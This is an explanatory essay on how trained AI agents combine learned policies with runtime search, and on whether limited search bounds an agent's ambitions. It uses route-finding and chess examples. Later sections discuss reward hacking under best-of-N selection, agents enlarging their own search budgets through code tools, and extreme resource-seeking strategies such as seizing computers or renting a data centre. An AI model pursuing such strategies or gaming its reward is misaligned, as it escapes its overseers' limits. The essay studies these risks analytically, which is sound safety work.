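# Learned Policies, Runtime Search and How Strongly Trained AI Agents Optimize

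## What it means for a trained agent to optimize strongly

To optimize is to steer outcomes towards those that rank high on some measure, such as shorter routes or more games won. A trained agent can do this by going straight from a situation to an action, using what it learned in training, or by searching while it runs, which means generating options and comparing them before it picks one. Many systems do both. The balance matters to AI safety researchers because an agent that searches can arrive at plans unlike anything it did in training, whereas one that acts from learned habit should mostly stay close to its past behaviour. Some researchers hope that an agent that does little searching will also be limited in what it tries to bring about. This is harder to assess for agents built on language models, because an agent that seldom searches by itself can write a program that searches.

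### One task, with and without search

Suppose a van has to visit 24 addresses by the shortest route, starting and ending at the same one. This is an example of the travelling salesman problem. If the direction of travel makes no difference, there are about 1.3 × 10²² possible round trips, far too many to check one by one.

Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search*, trained neural networks on problems of this kind with 10 to 24 stops. One network learned from examples of optimal routes. Another learned by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. The reward was the negative of the route's length. This is an *outcome reward* because it depended only on the finished route, not on how the network found it. Route length is the *objective*,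 the quantity used to rank outcomes.

Each trained network is a *policy*, which maps situations to actions. Here, it takes the map and the stops already visited and gives a probability for each possible next stop. The simplest way to produce a route is called greedy decoding. It takes the most probable next stop each time until none is left, which produces a single route without comparing it with any others.

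The same network can also supply routes to a search. In best-of-N sampling, a program draws N complete routes from the policy, measures them all and keeps the shortest. This is *explicit search*, which means generating options at runtime and comparing them by some measure of success. N sets the *search budget*, the amount of compute, time or trials available for the search. The network's internal settings don't change during the search, as Yan and colleagues point out, so the gain from searching depends heavily on what the policy already tends to propose. Search can also work without learning. Concorde, the conventional program that supplied their optimal routes, rules out large groups of routes until it can prove that no shorter route exists, and it has solved problems with up to 85,900 stops.

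*Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives figures showing how far each method gets, for networks of several sizes trained on routes with 100 stops. The gap below is how much longer the routes are than those from a strong conventional solver. A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.

| Network | Search at runtime | Average time per route | Gap |
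|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million parameters | none (greedy) | 0.002 seconds | 0.464% |
| 1.3 million parameters | beam search, 512 wide | 10 seconds | 0.0059% |
| 144 million parameters | none (greedy) | 0.07 seconds | 0.035% |
| 9 million parameters | beam search, 64 wide | 8 seconds | 0.0001% |

(Beam search carries a fixed number of promising partial routes forward at each step and drops the rest.)

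Searching closes most of the small network's gap but takes roughly five thousand times as long. The large network closes much of the same gap without searching. It uses more computation per answer than the small one, so heavy computation is not in itself a sign of search. On routes with 1,000 stops, a 9-million-parameter network answering greedily had a gap of 0.869%, smaller than the 1.35% that an older network reached using beam search with a width of 16.

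The greedy answers take little computation because most of the work was done in training. Luo and colleagues trained each network on about 61 million example problems. Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, calls this *amortized* optimization, which means doing a large computation once and reusing the result many times.

### Optimization strength in bits

Percentages of route length are no help in comparing a route finder with a chess program. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, put forward a more general measure in *Optimization* (2008) and developed it in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank all the possible outcomes. Count those that rank at least as high as the one the system achieved, divide by the number of all outcomes, and take the negative logarithm to base 2:

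strength in bits = −log₂ (outcomes ranked at least as high ÷ all outcomes)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of a system that achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good, so the optimization strength is 2 bits. Each further bit halves that share, so 20 bits means achieving an outcome in about the top millionth.

The van with 24 stops has about 1.3 × 10²² possible round trips, so finding the shortest one counts as about 73 bits of optimization. With 10 stops there are only 181,440 round trips, and finding the shortest counts as about 17 bits. The measured strength of finding the shortest route therefore depends heavily on the number of stops. One early commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that the number seemed to reflect the size of the problem space more than anything else.

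The number also depends on a baseline. Counting outcomes assumes they would all be equally likely without optimization, which is seldom realistic. The usual fix is to choose a default probability distribution over outcomes and use the probability it gives to doing at least this well. A route that looks remarkable compared with a random ordering of stops may look ordinary compared with what an experienced driver would do without thinking. Yudkowsky himself noticed that people give little credit to "obvious" solutions, however hard a chimpanzee would find them, because their own minds produce them without apparent effort.

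Choosing the baseline is easier for some systems than for others. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, contrasts a search algorithm, which is given a space of options and can evaluate them one after another, with a heat-seeking missile, which flies only one path. An observer has to decide what else the missile could have done, and different observers may decide differently. An agent acting in the world is often more like the missile, so an estimate in bits of how strongly it optimizes is usually rough.

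The formula uses only the rank of each outcome. The number of bits is the same whether the second-best route is a metre or a hundred kilometres longer than the best. The 2023 post looks for a version that accounts for how much better one outcome is than another, but does not find a satisfactory one.

### What search adds, and what a policy starts with

The measure can be used to calculate how much optimization a given amount of search produces. If a program compares 1,024 options and keeps the best, and there are no other options, the winner is one in 1,024, which is exactly 10 bits because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

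If the options are random draws from a much larger space, the result depends partly on luck. If each option is scored from 0 to 1 by the share of the space it beats, the chance that the best of n random draws scores no higher than τ is τⁿ, since all n draws have to score τ or below. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) use this fact in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. With n = 1,024, the best draw lands in the top 1/1,024 of the space about 63% of the time, and its average strength is a little under 11 bits. Doubling the number of draws adds about one bit, so each further bit takes about twice as many additional draws as the one before.

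*Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* (Wentworth, 2021) uses hiring to show how quickly a search grows as the requirements get stricter. A requirement worth k bits lets through one candidate in 2ᵏ, so finding one takes about 2ᵏ interviews, and testing everyone on Earth would provide only about 34 bits of selection. Training scales better, at least in principle, because the time needed to teach someone two independent skills is the sum of the times for each, while the number of interviews needed to find someone who already has both is the product of the numbers for each.

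Random sampling is a very poor way to plan the van's route for the same reason. About a thousand random orderings yield only 10 or 11 of the 73 available bits.

Now suppose that a trained policy's first guess always falls in the best thousandth of all routes. Without comparing any routes, the policy achieves at least log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, roughly the same as the program that sampled a thousand random routes. If its guesses are spread evenly over that best thousandth, drawing 1,024 of them and keeping the shortest adds roughly 10 more bits, for a total of about 20. A program sampling at random would need about a million routes to match that.

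The condition about spread matters in practice because more sampling cannot find options that the policy never produces. Beirami and colleagues describe a model with only two possible outputs, equally likely, one better than the other. Picking the best of many samples makes the better output nearly certain, but choosing the better of two is worth only one bit. Yan and colleagues saw a milder version of this limit in their route networks. The network trained purely by reinforcement learning had concentrated on a narrow set of good routes, and its results changed much more slowly with extra samples than those of the network trained on optimal examples.

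Discussions of best-of-n often use a related quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far selection has shifted the distribution of outputs away from the original policy. Beirami and colleagues proved that the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms, a formula that many papers gave as its exact value. For n = 1,024, this bound is about 8.6 bits. Because the divergence is measured relative to the original policy, a policy that was excellent from the start can have a divergence of zero and still produce very strong results.

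### Strength, search and ambition

Discussions of "powerful optimizers" tend to conflate how strong a result is, how much search went into it, and how much the agent is trying to achieve.

Yudkowsky's formula does not depend on how many options a system tried. Commenters objected to this in 2008, and one noted that if the resources used don't count, the "best" algorithm is usually exhaustive search. Yudkowsky suggested leaving the measure of strength unchanged and dividing it by the resources used to get a measure of intelligence. Keeping strength separate from the amount of search is useful here, because the large network in the table gets a strong result without searching, and the program that samples random routes gets a weak result despite searching a lot.

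*Ambition* is how good an outcome must be before the agent accepts it, and how much of the world that outcome covers. An agent that accepts any route in the better half of all routes aims for only one bit. (Decision theorists would call it a satisficer, as opposed to a maximizer, which always takes the option with the highest expected value.) If its policy happens to produce the shortest 24-stop route straight away, the result still carries 73 bits. Concorde searches hard and finds the best possible route, but its objective covers only the length of the tour, not how many vans the company owns. An agent could also aim for something vast, such as less traffic across a whole country, and have neither the policy nor the search to make progress toward it.

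Ambition is the hardest of the three to observe. An engineer can count samples and, after fixing a baseline, can at least estimate bits. But the engineer cannot tell from a single result what the agent would accept or what it would do with more resources.

### Agents that can reach their own budget

A language model is also a policy. It maps the text so far to probabilities for the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers first train it to predict text, then adjust it, often by reinforcement learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes one common form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for tasks such as mathematics and programming. If the reward depends only on a check of the final answer, it is an outcome reward, like the route network's.

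A *language-model agent* is such a model run in a loop in which it can use tools and receive the results. The *scaffold* is the program around the model that controls when it runs, what input it gets and which tools it can use. To use a tool, the model writes a *tool call*, a piece of text in an agreed format. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. A tool can also start a *subagent*, another model instance with its own task.

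Given the van's 24 addresses, an agent like this might name a route immediately. It might first write out a few candidates and compare them; Millidge regards such chains of thought as a very basic form of runtime search. It might also write a short program that samples a million routes and run it through a tool call, or assign parts of the map to subagents.

In the route experiments, a person chose N, and the network's outputs could not change it. The language-model agent can partly control its own search budget through its actions. How much control it has depends on the scaffold. An agent with no tools and a cap of a few hundred tokens can do almost no extra search, whatever its goal. An agent with a code tool and spare processor time can change one number in a loop from a thousand to a million, which adds about ten bits of random search and takes almost no extra reasoning.

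The policy still has to produce that larger number, but it does so without comparing routes. It can write the number as it would any familiar line of code. An agent might write the same line because it has a represented goal of optimizing harder or because programs in its training data often had loops that long.

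## Learned policies and explicit search defined exactly

The van's addresses change from day to day, while the measure of a good route stays the same. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, describes families of related problems like this with one formula:

y\*(x) ∈ argmin_y f(y; x)

Here x is the *context*, whatever changes from one problem to the next, such as the day's addresses. A candidate solution, such as a route, is y, and f is the objective to minimize, such as the route's length. The argmin is the set of solutions with the lowest value of f, and y\*(x) is one of them. Amos works mainly with continuous quantities, such as the torques on a robot's joints, but the same definitions apply to routes and chess moves.

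Explicit search solves this problem from scratch for each x. A program searching for today's route does not use yesterday's, and it may return a worse route than y\*(x) if its search budget runs out.

Amortization moves the optimization into training. A developer chooses a model ŷ_θ(x), usually a neural network with parameters θ, and adjusts θ over many contexts drawn from a distribution p(x) until the model predicts y\*(x) well. Each new problem then takes one evaluation of the model. In an amortized policy, x is the agent's situation, y is its action, and the objective f is the negative of the agent's expected total reward after taking that action.

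Amortizing saves compute overall only if similar problems keep coming up. If training uses C units of compute, one search uses s and one prediction uses a, the savings equal the training compute after C/(s − a) problems. Amos gives an example from training a model of handwritten digits, where each training step required solutions to 1,024 small optimization problems. Solving them from scratch took 8 seconds, while a learned predictor produced solutions of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds. Over millions of steps, that difference can reduce the training time from a month to hours.

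### Two ways to train the predictor

The training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, can take two main forms. One compares the prediction with a known solution, and the other applies the objective to the prediction itself:

L_reg(θ) = E_{x∼p(x)} ‖y\*(x) − ŷ_θ(x)‖²

L_obj(θ) = E_{x∼p(x)} f(ŷ_θ(x); x)

E means the average over contexts drawn from p(x). Training with the regression loss, L_reg, requires a supply of solved problems, which may be hard to obtain, but the developer never has to compute f. Training with the objective loss, L_obj, requires no solved problems, but the developer has to evaluate f many times, and usually its gradient (the direction in which f rises fastest), and training can get stuck at a solution that is only locally good.

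The regression loss works poorly when a problem has more than one good answer. Suppose a robot can pass a pillar equally well one metre to the left or one metre to the right, and the solved examples contain both equally often. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is an offset of zero, which sends the robot into the pillar. The objective loss avoids this because a path on either side scores well and the middle scores badly. Even when there is a single best answer, two predictions equally far from it can differ greatly in quality, but L_reg penalizes them equally.

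Yan and colleagues' route networks illustrate both approaches. One learned from optimal routes, using a regression loss that compares probabilities instead of distances. Control researchers call this behavioural cloning. The other learned by reinforcement learning on the objective itself, with a reward of −f. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* treats reinforcement learning as a way to use L_obj when a useful gradient of f cannot be computed. Both trained networks can produce a route without measuring its length.

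### Using the objective at runtime

Amos calls a model *fully amortized* if it has no access to f when it answers, and *semi-amortized* if it does. A typical semi-amortized model begins with a learned first guess, ŷ⁰ = θ, and improves it by K steps of gradient descent:

ŷᵗ = ŷᵗ⁻¹ − α ∇_y f(ŷᵗ⁻¹; x), for t = 1, …, K

The number α sets the step size. Training adjusts the first guess so that the answer after K steps is good, even if the guess itself is poor. Other models learn the update rule as well. *Iterative Amortized Inference* classifies methods by whether they amortize the starting point, the updates or the whole mapping from problem to answer.

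Warm-starting is a simpler arrangement that trains a model to make a good first guess, then passes the guess to an ordinary solver. The training ignores what the solver will do. Best-of-N sampling with a route network is similar, since the network learned to propose good single routes and a separate program measures N of them. The network is fully amortized on its own, but not in combination with the program.

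### Direct and amortized optimization

Millidge brought this distinction into discussions of AI safety in a 2022 post, using *direct optimization* to mean explicit search. Readers found errors in the post's formulas, and one suggested a corrected pair that agrees with Amos's. A direct optimizer computes an argmin over possible actions while it runs, whereas for an amortized optimizer the argmin is over the model's parameters and is computed during training.

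*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* compares what direct and amortized optimizers would do with unlimited compute. A direct optimizer would find the best solution according to its objective. An amortized optimizer would arrive at the Bayes-optimal posterior over solutions given its data, the best possible probabilistic prediction of which solution its dataset would pair with the problem. Millidge's example is a language model asked for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves AI alignment. More compute makes the model better at predicting text like its training data, which contains people's speculations about such a solution but no such textbook.

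This leads Millidge to expect amortized agents, unlike direct optimizers, to stay close to their past behaviour. The main danger from amortized agents would then be that they generalize badly.

The contrast is weaker for a model trained on the objective. L_obj is an average over contexts, so a sufficiently flexible model minimizes it by minimizing f separately for each x. With unlimited training, the model would output y\*(x), the answer unlimited search would find, for every context that p(x) covers. One commenter argued similarly that in reinforcement learning, extra compute would mostly go into gathering more experience. That experience would include the unwanted solutions a direct optimizer might discover, unless something kept the agent away from them, and the policy could learn them. Millidge's limit therefore applies more to a model that imitates a fixed dataset than to one trained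 by reward. Neither loss constrains the model in contexts that p(x) leaves out.

Even unlimited search may not find a plan that works. *Selection vs Control* points out that an agent that searches for plans usually tests them in a model of the world, and the plan that looks best there may fail in reality.

### How Go and chess programs combine the two

In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, a program from the company DeepMind that learned Go entirely by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of who will win, v. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses both. It explores possible continuations one simulation at a time, and at each position along the way it follows the move with the highest value of

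Q + U, with U proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average of the value estimates for the positions searched so far after that move. P is the probability that the network gave the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. U is therefore higher for moves that the learned policy considers probable and the search has rarely tried. On reaching a new position, the program runs the network once, stores the move probabilities and averages the value estimate into the Q of every move on the path that led there.

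*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) gives an example of how this changes a decision. The network may rate a move that wins a pawn highest. If the search finds a dangerous reply for the opponent, it lowers its estimate of the move and runs more of its remaining simulations on a safer one.

After a fixed number of simulations (1,600 in AlphaGo Zero's first training run), the visit counts become a new set of move probabilities, π. These are usually much better than the p that guided the search. The program samples its move from π, and at the end of the game the network trains on the loss

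l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

where z records who won. The middle term moves the network's probabilities toward those found by the search, and the last one keeps the parameters small. This is mostly a regression loss, except that nobody supplied the solutions. The search's own results stand in for y\*(x), and the better network then guides the next search. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and needed no human games.

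Players' strength is usually measured by Elo rating, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of the time. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) measured two chess programs with and without tree search: AlphaZero, which applied the same method to chess, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. The table compares their results with those for AlphaGo Zero and for Braun's program, which trained for two and a half days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Ratings are comparable only within a row, except that the two middle rows share a scale.

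| Program | Learned policy alone | With tree search | Search per move | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 5 seconds | Silver and colleagues |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 400 simulations | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,292 | 2,858 | 400 simulations | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Braun's program (chess) | 1,658 | 3,251 | 100,000 simulations | Braun |

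Search made a large difference in every case, but AlphaGo Zero's policy was strong even without it. Its Elo rating of 3,055 was close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that used search to beat the European champion in 2015.

The gains from search diminish as the number of simulations grows. Braun's program reached 2,456 points with 100 simulations per move and 2,925 with 1,000. Increasing this to 10,000 added 189 points, and increasing it to 100,000 added 137 more.

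### Chess "without search"

Ruoss and colleagues also tried to amortize Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess engines. They had it spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in positions from ten million games. This produced 15.3 billion scored moves and would have taken one processor about 24 years. They then trained networks to predict the scores. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, earned a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

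That figure was the headline result, but the same network rated only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that this may be because people often resign lost games while programs play on, and because programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely. The two groups of players also rarely meet, so their ratings may not be comparable. The researchers also let Stockfish choose among the network's top moves in overwhelmingly won positions, where the network tended to wander among winning moves without finishing the game.

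Describing this chess program as playing "without search" is also not quite accurate. The network scores each legal move separately and the program plays the one with the highest score, which is an explicit search one move ahead. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes it as a depth-one search and notes that such searches still beat policies that name a move directly. Leela also played better this way, rating 2,418 when it chose moves by its value estimates one move ahead, compared with 2,292 for its policy alone.

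Newer networks have beaten these results. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) rated their network on the same scale, fixing the 2024 network at 2,299. The new network scored 2,374 when it chose a move directly, using less than a fiftieth of the older network's computation per move. Looking one move ahead raised its score to 2,466.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, advise against calling such networks "grandmaster-level". They know of no test at the slow time controls of serious tournaments. The evidence from games against people comes from fast online play, apart from one five-game exhibition. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a Leela policy won all five games against one player rated a little over 2,100, well below grandmaster strength.

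Miłosz and colleagues also explain why training a policy to copy a search is not quite the same as training it to play without one. The visit counts it copies are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that cannot search. Its training games also came from a stronger player that used search, so when the policy plays alone, it reaches positions it saw less often in training. When they trained the Chessformer network further on games it played without search, its accuracy on chess puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly. Another copy, trained on puzzles alone, improved most at tactics but lost about 260 Elo points.

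The best chess engines, including Stockfish and Leela, still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives their computer-chess ratings in April 2026 as 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela. Better policies have also made search stronger. Monroe and colleagues found that their network raised the full Leela engine's rating by more than 100 points, and engines of this design have beaten Stockfish in several tournaments.

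### Trading training for search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search a better-trained policy can replace. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The models were trained on boards of various sizes, and saved versions of them played with different amounts of search. On a 9 × 9 board, a model given ten times as much training compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the runtime compute. This trade-off held until the search was down to a single position.

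Jones had expected search at runtime to need much less compute than training for the same improvement, because search has to solve only the current position, while training has to improve play across all possible positions. In Amos's notation, training minimizes an average over x, while search handles one x at a time. At the measured rate, training can still be a good substitute for runtime compute, especially when a model will play many games. But the rate comes from one simple game on small boards, and Jones did not know whether other games would behave the same way, so it would be unwise to apply the factor of 15 to chess, let alone to language-model agents.

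### Selection, control and the thermostat

Demski's distinction between selection and control overlaps with the one between search and policy but isn't identical to it. A *selection* process can try any option, get feedback on it, discard it and try another, and only its final choice matters. A *control* process gets one attempt, in which each action affects what it can do next. A route network using greedy decoding is a controller because it commits to each stop before choosing the next, whereas best-of-N sampling selects among finished routes.

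The same program can be a controller and also run a search. A chess program is a controller because every move it plays counts and it cannot take one back. Within each turn, though, it may examine thousands of continuations and discard nearly all of them. *Selection vs Control* observes that the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it.

A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a setting and turns the heating on or off. It is not searching, because it does not generate options or compute an argmin. It is also not an amortized policy in Amos's strict sense, because nobody trained it, although its designer worked out the right response in advance. Yet it reliably steers the room into a narrow range of temperatures, which counts as optimization when measured in bits.

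Demski quotes a definition from an essay on trained models that themselves optimize. It says an optimizer must search internally for options that score well on an explicitly represented objective. This would exclude the thermostat, as well as a bottle cap, however well it keeps water in the bottle. Demski finds the definition too narrow because it also excludes plants, which achieve complicated results in complicated surroundings through many feedback loops, apparently without representing a target.

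A thermostat, unlike a bottle cap, uses feedback. It reacts to the temperature whatever the cause, so it responds to an open window or a room full of guests even though its designer foresaw neither. A learned policy that observes the results of its actions can do the same, so an agent without search can persistently pursue an outcome through disturbances that are new to it. But if the boiler breaks, the thermostat keeps signaling for heat. Finding an electric heater would require either a learned response to broken boilers or a search for other ways to warm the room.

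Demski looked for an exact boundary between selection and control and did not find one. Perfect feedback does not separate the two, since a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller, and game-tree searches are selection processes that rely on imperfect evaluations. A better criterion is whether only the final result matters or every step does, but evolution by natural selection is clearly a selection process even though every generation's outcomes matter.

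### A range or two operations

Some readers of Millidge's post see direct and amortized optimization as two ends of a range. Semi-amortized models support this view. With K = 0 gradient steps, the model returns its learned guess, and as K grows, the learned part matters less. Best-of-N sampling can be varied in the same way, starting at N = 1. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* also describes a case where training the model by gradient descent on L_obj is exactly the same calculation as solving a problem by gradient descent. This happens when p(x) contains only that problem and the model's output is just its parameters.

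People also combine learned policies with explicit search. Millidge cites cognitive science research suggesting that people mostly act from habit when a task is familiar or they are under mental load, and plan ahead when a task is new and they have attention to spare. He expects advanced AI systems to be hybrids that rely mainly on amortization.

Even in systems that mix the two, evaluating a learned mapping and comparing generated options against a measure are different operations. They respond differently when the objective changes. If the van's owner now wants the route with the lowest tolls, a search program needs only a new f, and its next answer will reflect the change. The route network will keep producing short routes until someone retrains it. Training and search coincide in the single-problem case only because there is no second problem on which to reuse the result.

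This test gives a less clear result for a language model, because the model's instructions are part of x. A model told to avoid tolls may immediately produce a suitable route if its training covered enough similar requests. It has then generalized from training, which it may do well or badly, without comparing any routes by their tolls.

The reply is right about the operations, but whole systems can still fairly be described as falling along a range. A label such as "amortized agent" is therefore less useful than a description of which parts search, how many options they compare and what measure they use. One commenter asked Millidge how to classify an agent that solves a problem by writing a program. On this account, the agent and the program are classified separately.

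### Search inside a network

This accounting gets harder if a network searches internally. Amos's definition of full amortization depends only on whether the model can access f at runtime. A network could meet that definition and still compare several possible moves within a single evaluation, using a measure it learned in training. An observer counting the network's evaluations would count one and conclude that there was no search.

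Chess networks offer some evidence of this. Researchers led by Erik Jenner reported in 2024 that a Leela policy network represents future moves while choosing the present one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studied the same 15-layer network and found that learned preferences can override this look-ahead. According to Miłosz and colleagues' summary of such findings, in puzzles with a single winning move, the middle layers often compute that move, and the final layer then replaces it with a safer-looking one. An intervention on the network's activity reversed the override in most of these cases. So even when something like search happens inside a network, it does not necessarily determine what the network does.

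Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Networks with 4 layers solved 40.5% of puzzles and those with 8 solved 79.5%, but going beyond 16 layers brought no further improvement. The researchers had reasoned that more layers might let a network do more steps of an iterative calculation like search. The results are compatible with that, though deeper networks can perform better for many other reasons.

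Millidge doubts that powerful search fits easily inside current networks, because each evaluation passes through a fixed number of layers and tree search needs repetition and branching. A commenter thought this too confident, because little is known about which algorithms such networks can contain. The fixed number of layers does at least limit how much search a single evaluation can do. A language model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back in, so that each evaluation builds on earlier ones.

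## The argument that limited search keeps an agent's ambitions limited

The hope that an agent with little runtime search will also have limited ambitions depends on several separate claims. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Extreme strategies, such as seizing a city's computers to plan a delivery route, are rare among possible plans and unlike the agent's past behaviour.
2. Finding one takes a lot of explicit search.
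3. An amortized policy does little search and stays near the behaviour that succeeded in training.
4. Someone other than the agent fixes its search budget.
5. So the agent will not pursue extreme strategies, whatever its objective.

The argument is attractive because it is meant to apply whatever the agent's objective is. If it worked, developers could rule out extreme behaviour without knowing what an agent is trying to achieve.

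A short calculation shows how the premises fit together. Suppose a policy proposes an extreme strategy with probability p, and a program draws n proposals and keeps the one with the highest score. The program can choose the extreme strategy only if it turns up among the draws, so

P(extreme strategy chosen) ≤ n × p

If each draw has a one-in-a-million chance (p) of producing a particular strategy and the program makes 16 draws (n), the probability that it chooses that strategy is at most 16 in a million, however high the strategy scores. With a million draws, the strategy turns up at least once about 63% of the time, and the program will choose it if it scores best. The argument therefore holds only if p is tiny and n stays modest.

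### How rare extreme strategies are

Similar arithmetic underlies the *quantilizer*, a design by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a baseline distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from a top fraction, such as the top 10%. No action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the baseline, so the expected harm is at most ten times the baseline's. Picking from the top 1% raises that limit to a hundred times. If extreme strategies are rare enough among ordinary actions, an agent can do several bits of optimization and still be unlikely to choose one.

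The bound applies to each choice separately. An agent that makes 100,000 choices, each with a 16-in-a-million chance of something extreme, should do something extreme once or twice. Taylor also found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

A strategy can also be rare among all plans but common among the best ones. *Limited AGI*, an article on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI alignment, notes that gaining resources and thinking power helps with almost any goal. Renting a data centre would hardly ever appear in a random plan for delivering parcels, but it might appear in many of the thousand plans most likely to succeed. The first premise is therefore fairly safe for an agent's unfiltered proposals, but less safe for plans that have already been strongly selected.

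### How much search it takes to find one

Experiments with best-of-N sampling support the idea that search brings out unwanted solutions. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on a measure in a way that defeats its purpose. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, for a broad class of selection methods, selecting more strongly on an imperfect score first improves the true result and then makes it worse. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines the same problem in models that control robots from camera images and instructions. As the number of candidate actions grew, selection increasingly favoured actions whose predicted scores were too high.

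The researchers reduced the problem by choosing randomly among high-scoring candidates instead of always taking the top one. With 75 candidates, the better settings raised the rate of safely completed tasks 8 to 9 percentage points above the policy's 43.8% without selection. Choosing too randomly lost most of that gain. The benefit of less search pressure is consistent with the argument, but choosing from 75 candidates is only about six bits of selection, so even a small search can cause trouble. However, choosing a robot movement that was scored too highly is very different from planning to seize computers.

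The amount of search needed to find a strategy depends on how probable the policy makes it, not on how drastic its effects would be. "Buy every van in the city" is a drastic way to speed up deliveries, but it is only six words long, and a language model that has read about such schemes could propose one on its first attempt. Only strategies that the policy seldom generates need a lot of search, so the argument depends mostly on the claim that a learned policy stays near familiar behaviour.

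### How far a trained policy can stray

Millidge makes the best case that limited search keeps an agent's ambitions limited. With enough compute, a planner can depart arbitrarily far from its earlier behaviour. What a learned policy does in a new situation depends entirely on how its network generalizes, and current networks almost certainly cannot generalize accurately to situations arbitrarily far from their training. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* therefore predicts fewer sudden jumps in capability for agents that rely on learned policies. If unsafe behaviour is rare in the training data, extra compute should make these agents safer.

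Some recent studies of reinforcement learning in language models are consistent with this view. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that the training changes how often a model uses its existing reasoning strategies, without introducing new ones. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before a short period of this training but right afterwards. The earlier version solved all 29 when allowed 64 attempts at each. The same study found that longer training could modestly improve reasoning.

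In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how many of a model's choices reinforcement learning had to change. On 120 competition mathematics problems, the base model's accuracy was 10.0%, and that of a version trained with reinforcement learning was 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain in accuracy. Just making the base model start with the word "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain.

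This is good evidence that the two policies are close when measured token by token, but their answers were much less alike. The substitutions nearly doubled the average length, from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, because each substituted token changed the text that the base model then continued. A small change in a policy can therefore lead to very different behaviour, and in an agent the changed token might be the one that starts a tool call.

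Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found a case where training did produce new strategies. They invented a puzzle in which a model shortens a string of letters step by step, and pretrained a small model on the basic steps. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using an outcome reward. Some of the training problems had ordinary solutions that were too long for the model's 256-token limit. The model learned to combine several basic steps into one. For example, it could replace "bae" directly with "a", without first writing "bc". It reused these shortcuts across problems.

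Before this training, the model had solved 17.5% of 80 test problems within 1,024 attempts each, and none at the two hardest levels. Afterwards, it could reliably solve hard problems within 16 attempts. The researchers got a similar result with an existing language model that simplified logic circuits. The search took place during training, which stored the results in the policy, much as AlphaGo Zero's network stores the results of tree search. These shortcuts were harmless and valid, but they did not appear in the pretraining data. Fine-tuning the model only on its own successful attempts produced many more invalid shortcuts and stopped improving it earlier.

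An agent that has absorbed procedures in this way may also write out less of its reasoning. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Short written reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a policy can reach only simple solutions.

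### Close to the model, far from the people

Millidge's claim is about accuracy, and a network that generalizes inaccurately may do something nobody foresaw. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect this from an agent that developers train by reward while keeping it statistically close to a model of human behaviour.

If an event never occurred in the training data, the data is equally consistent with people carrying on as usual after it and with people starting to behave quite differently. An ideal predictor has to give some probability to both, and more to behaviour with a short description. Reinforcement learning can then amplify the simple, strange behaviour if it earns more reward.

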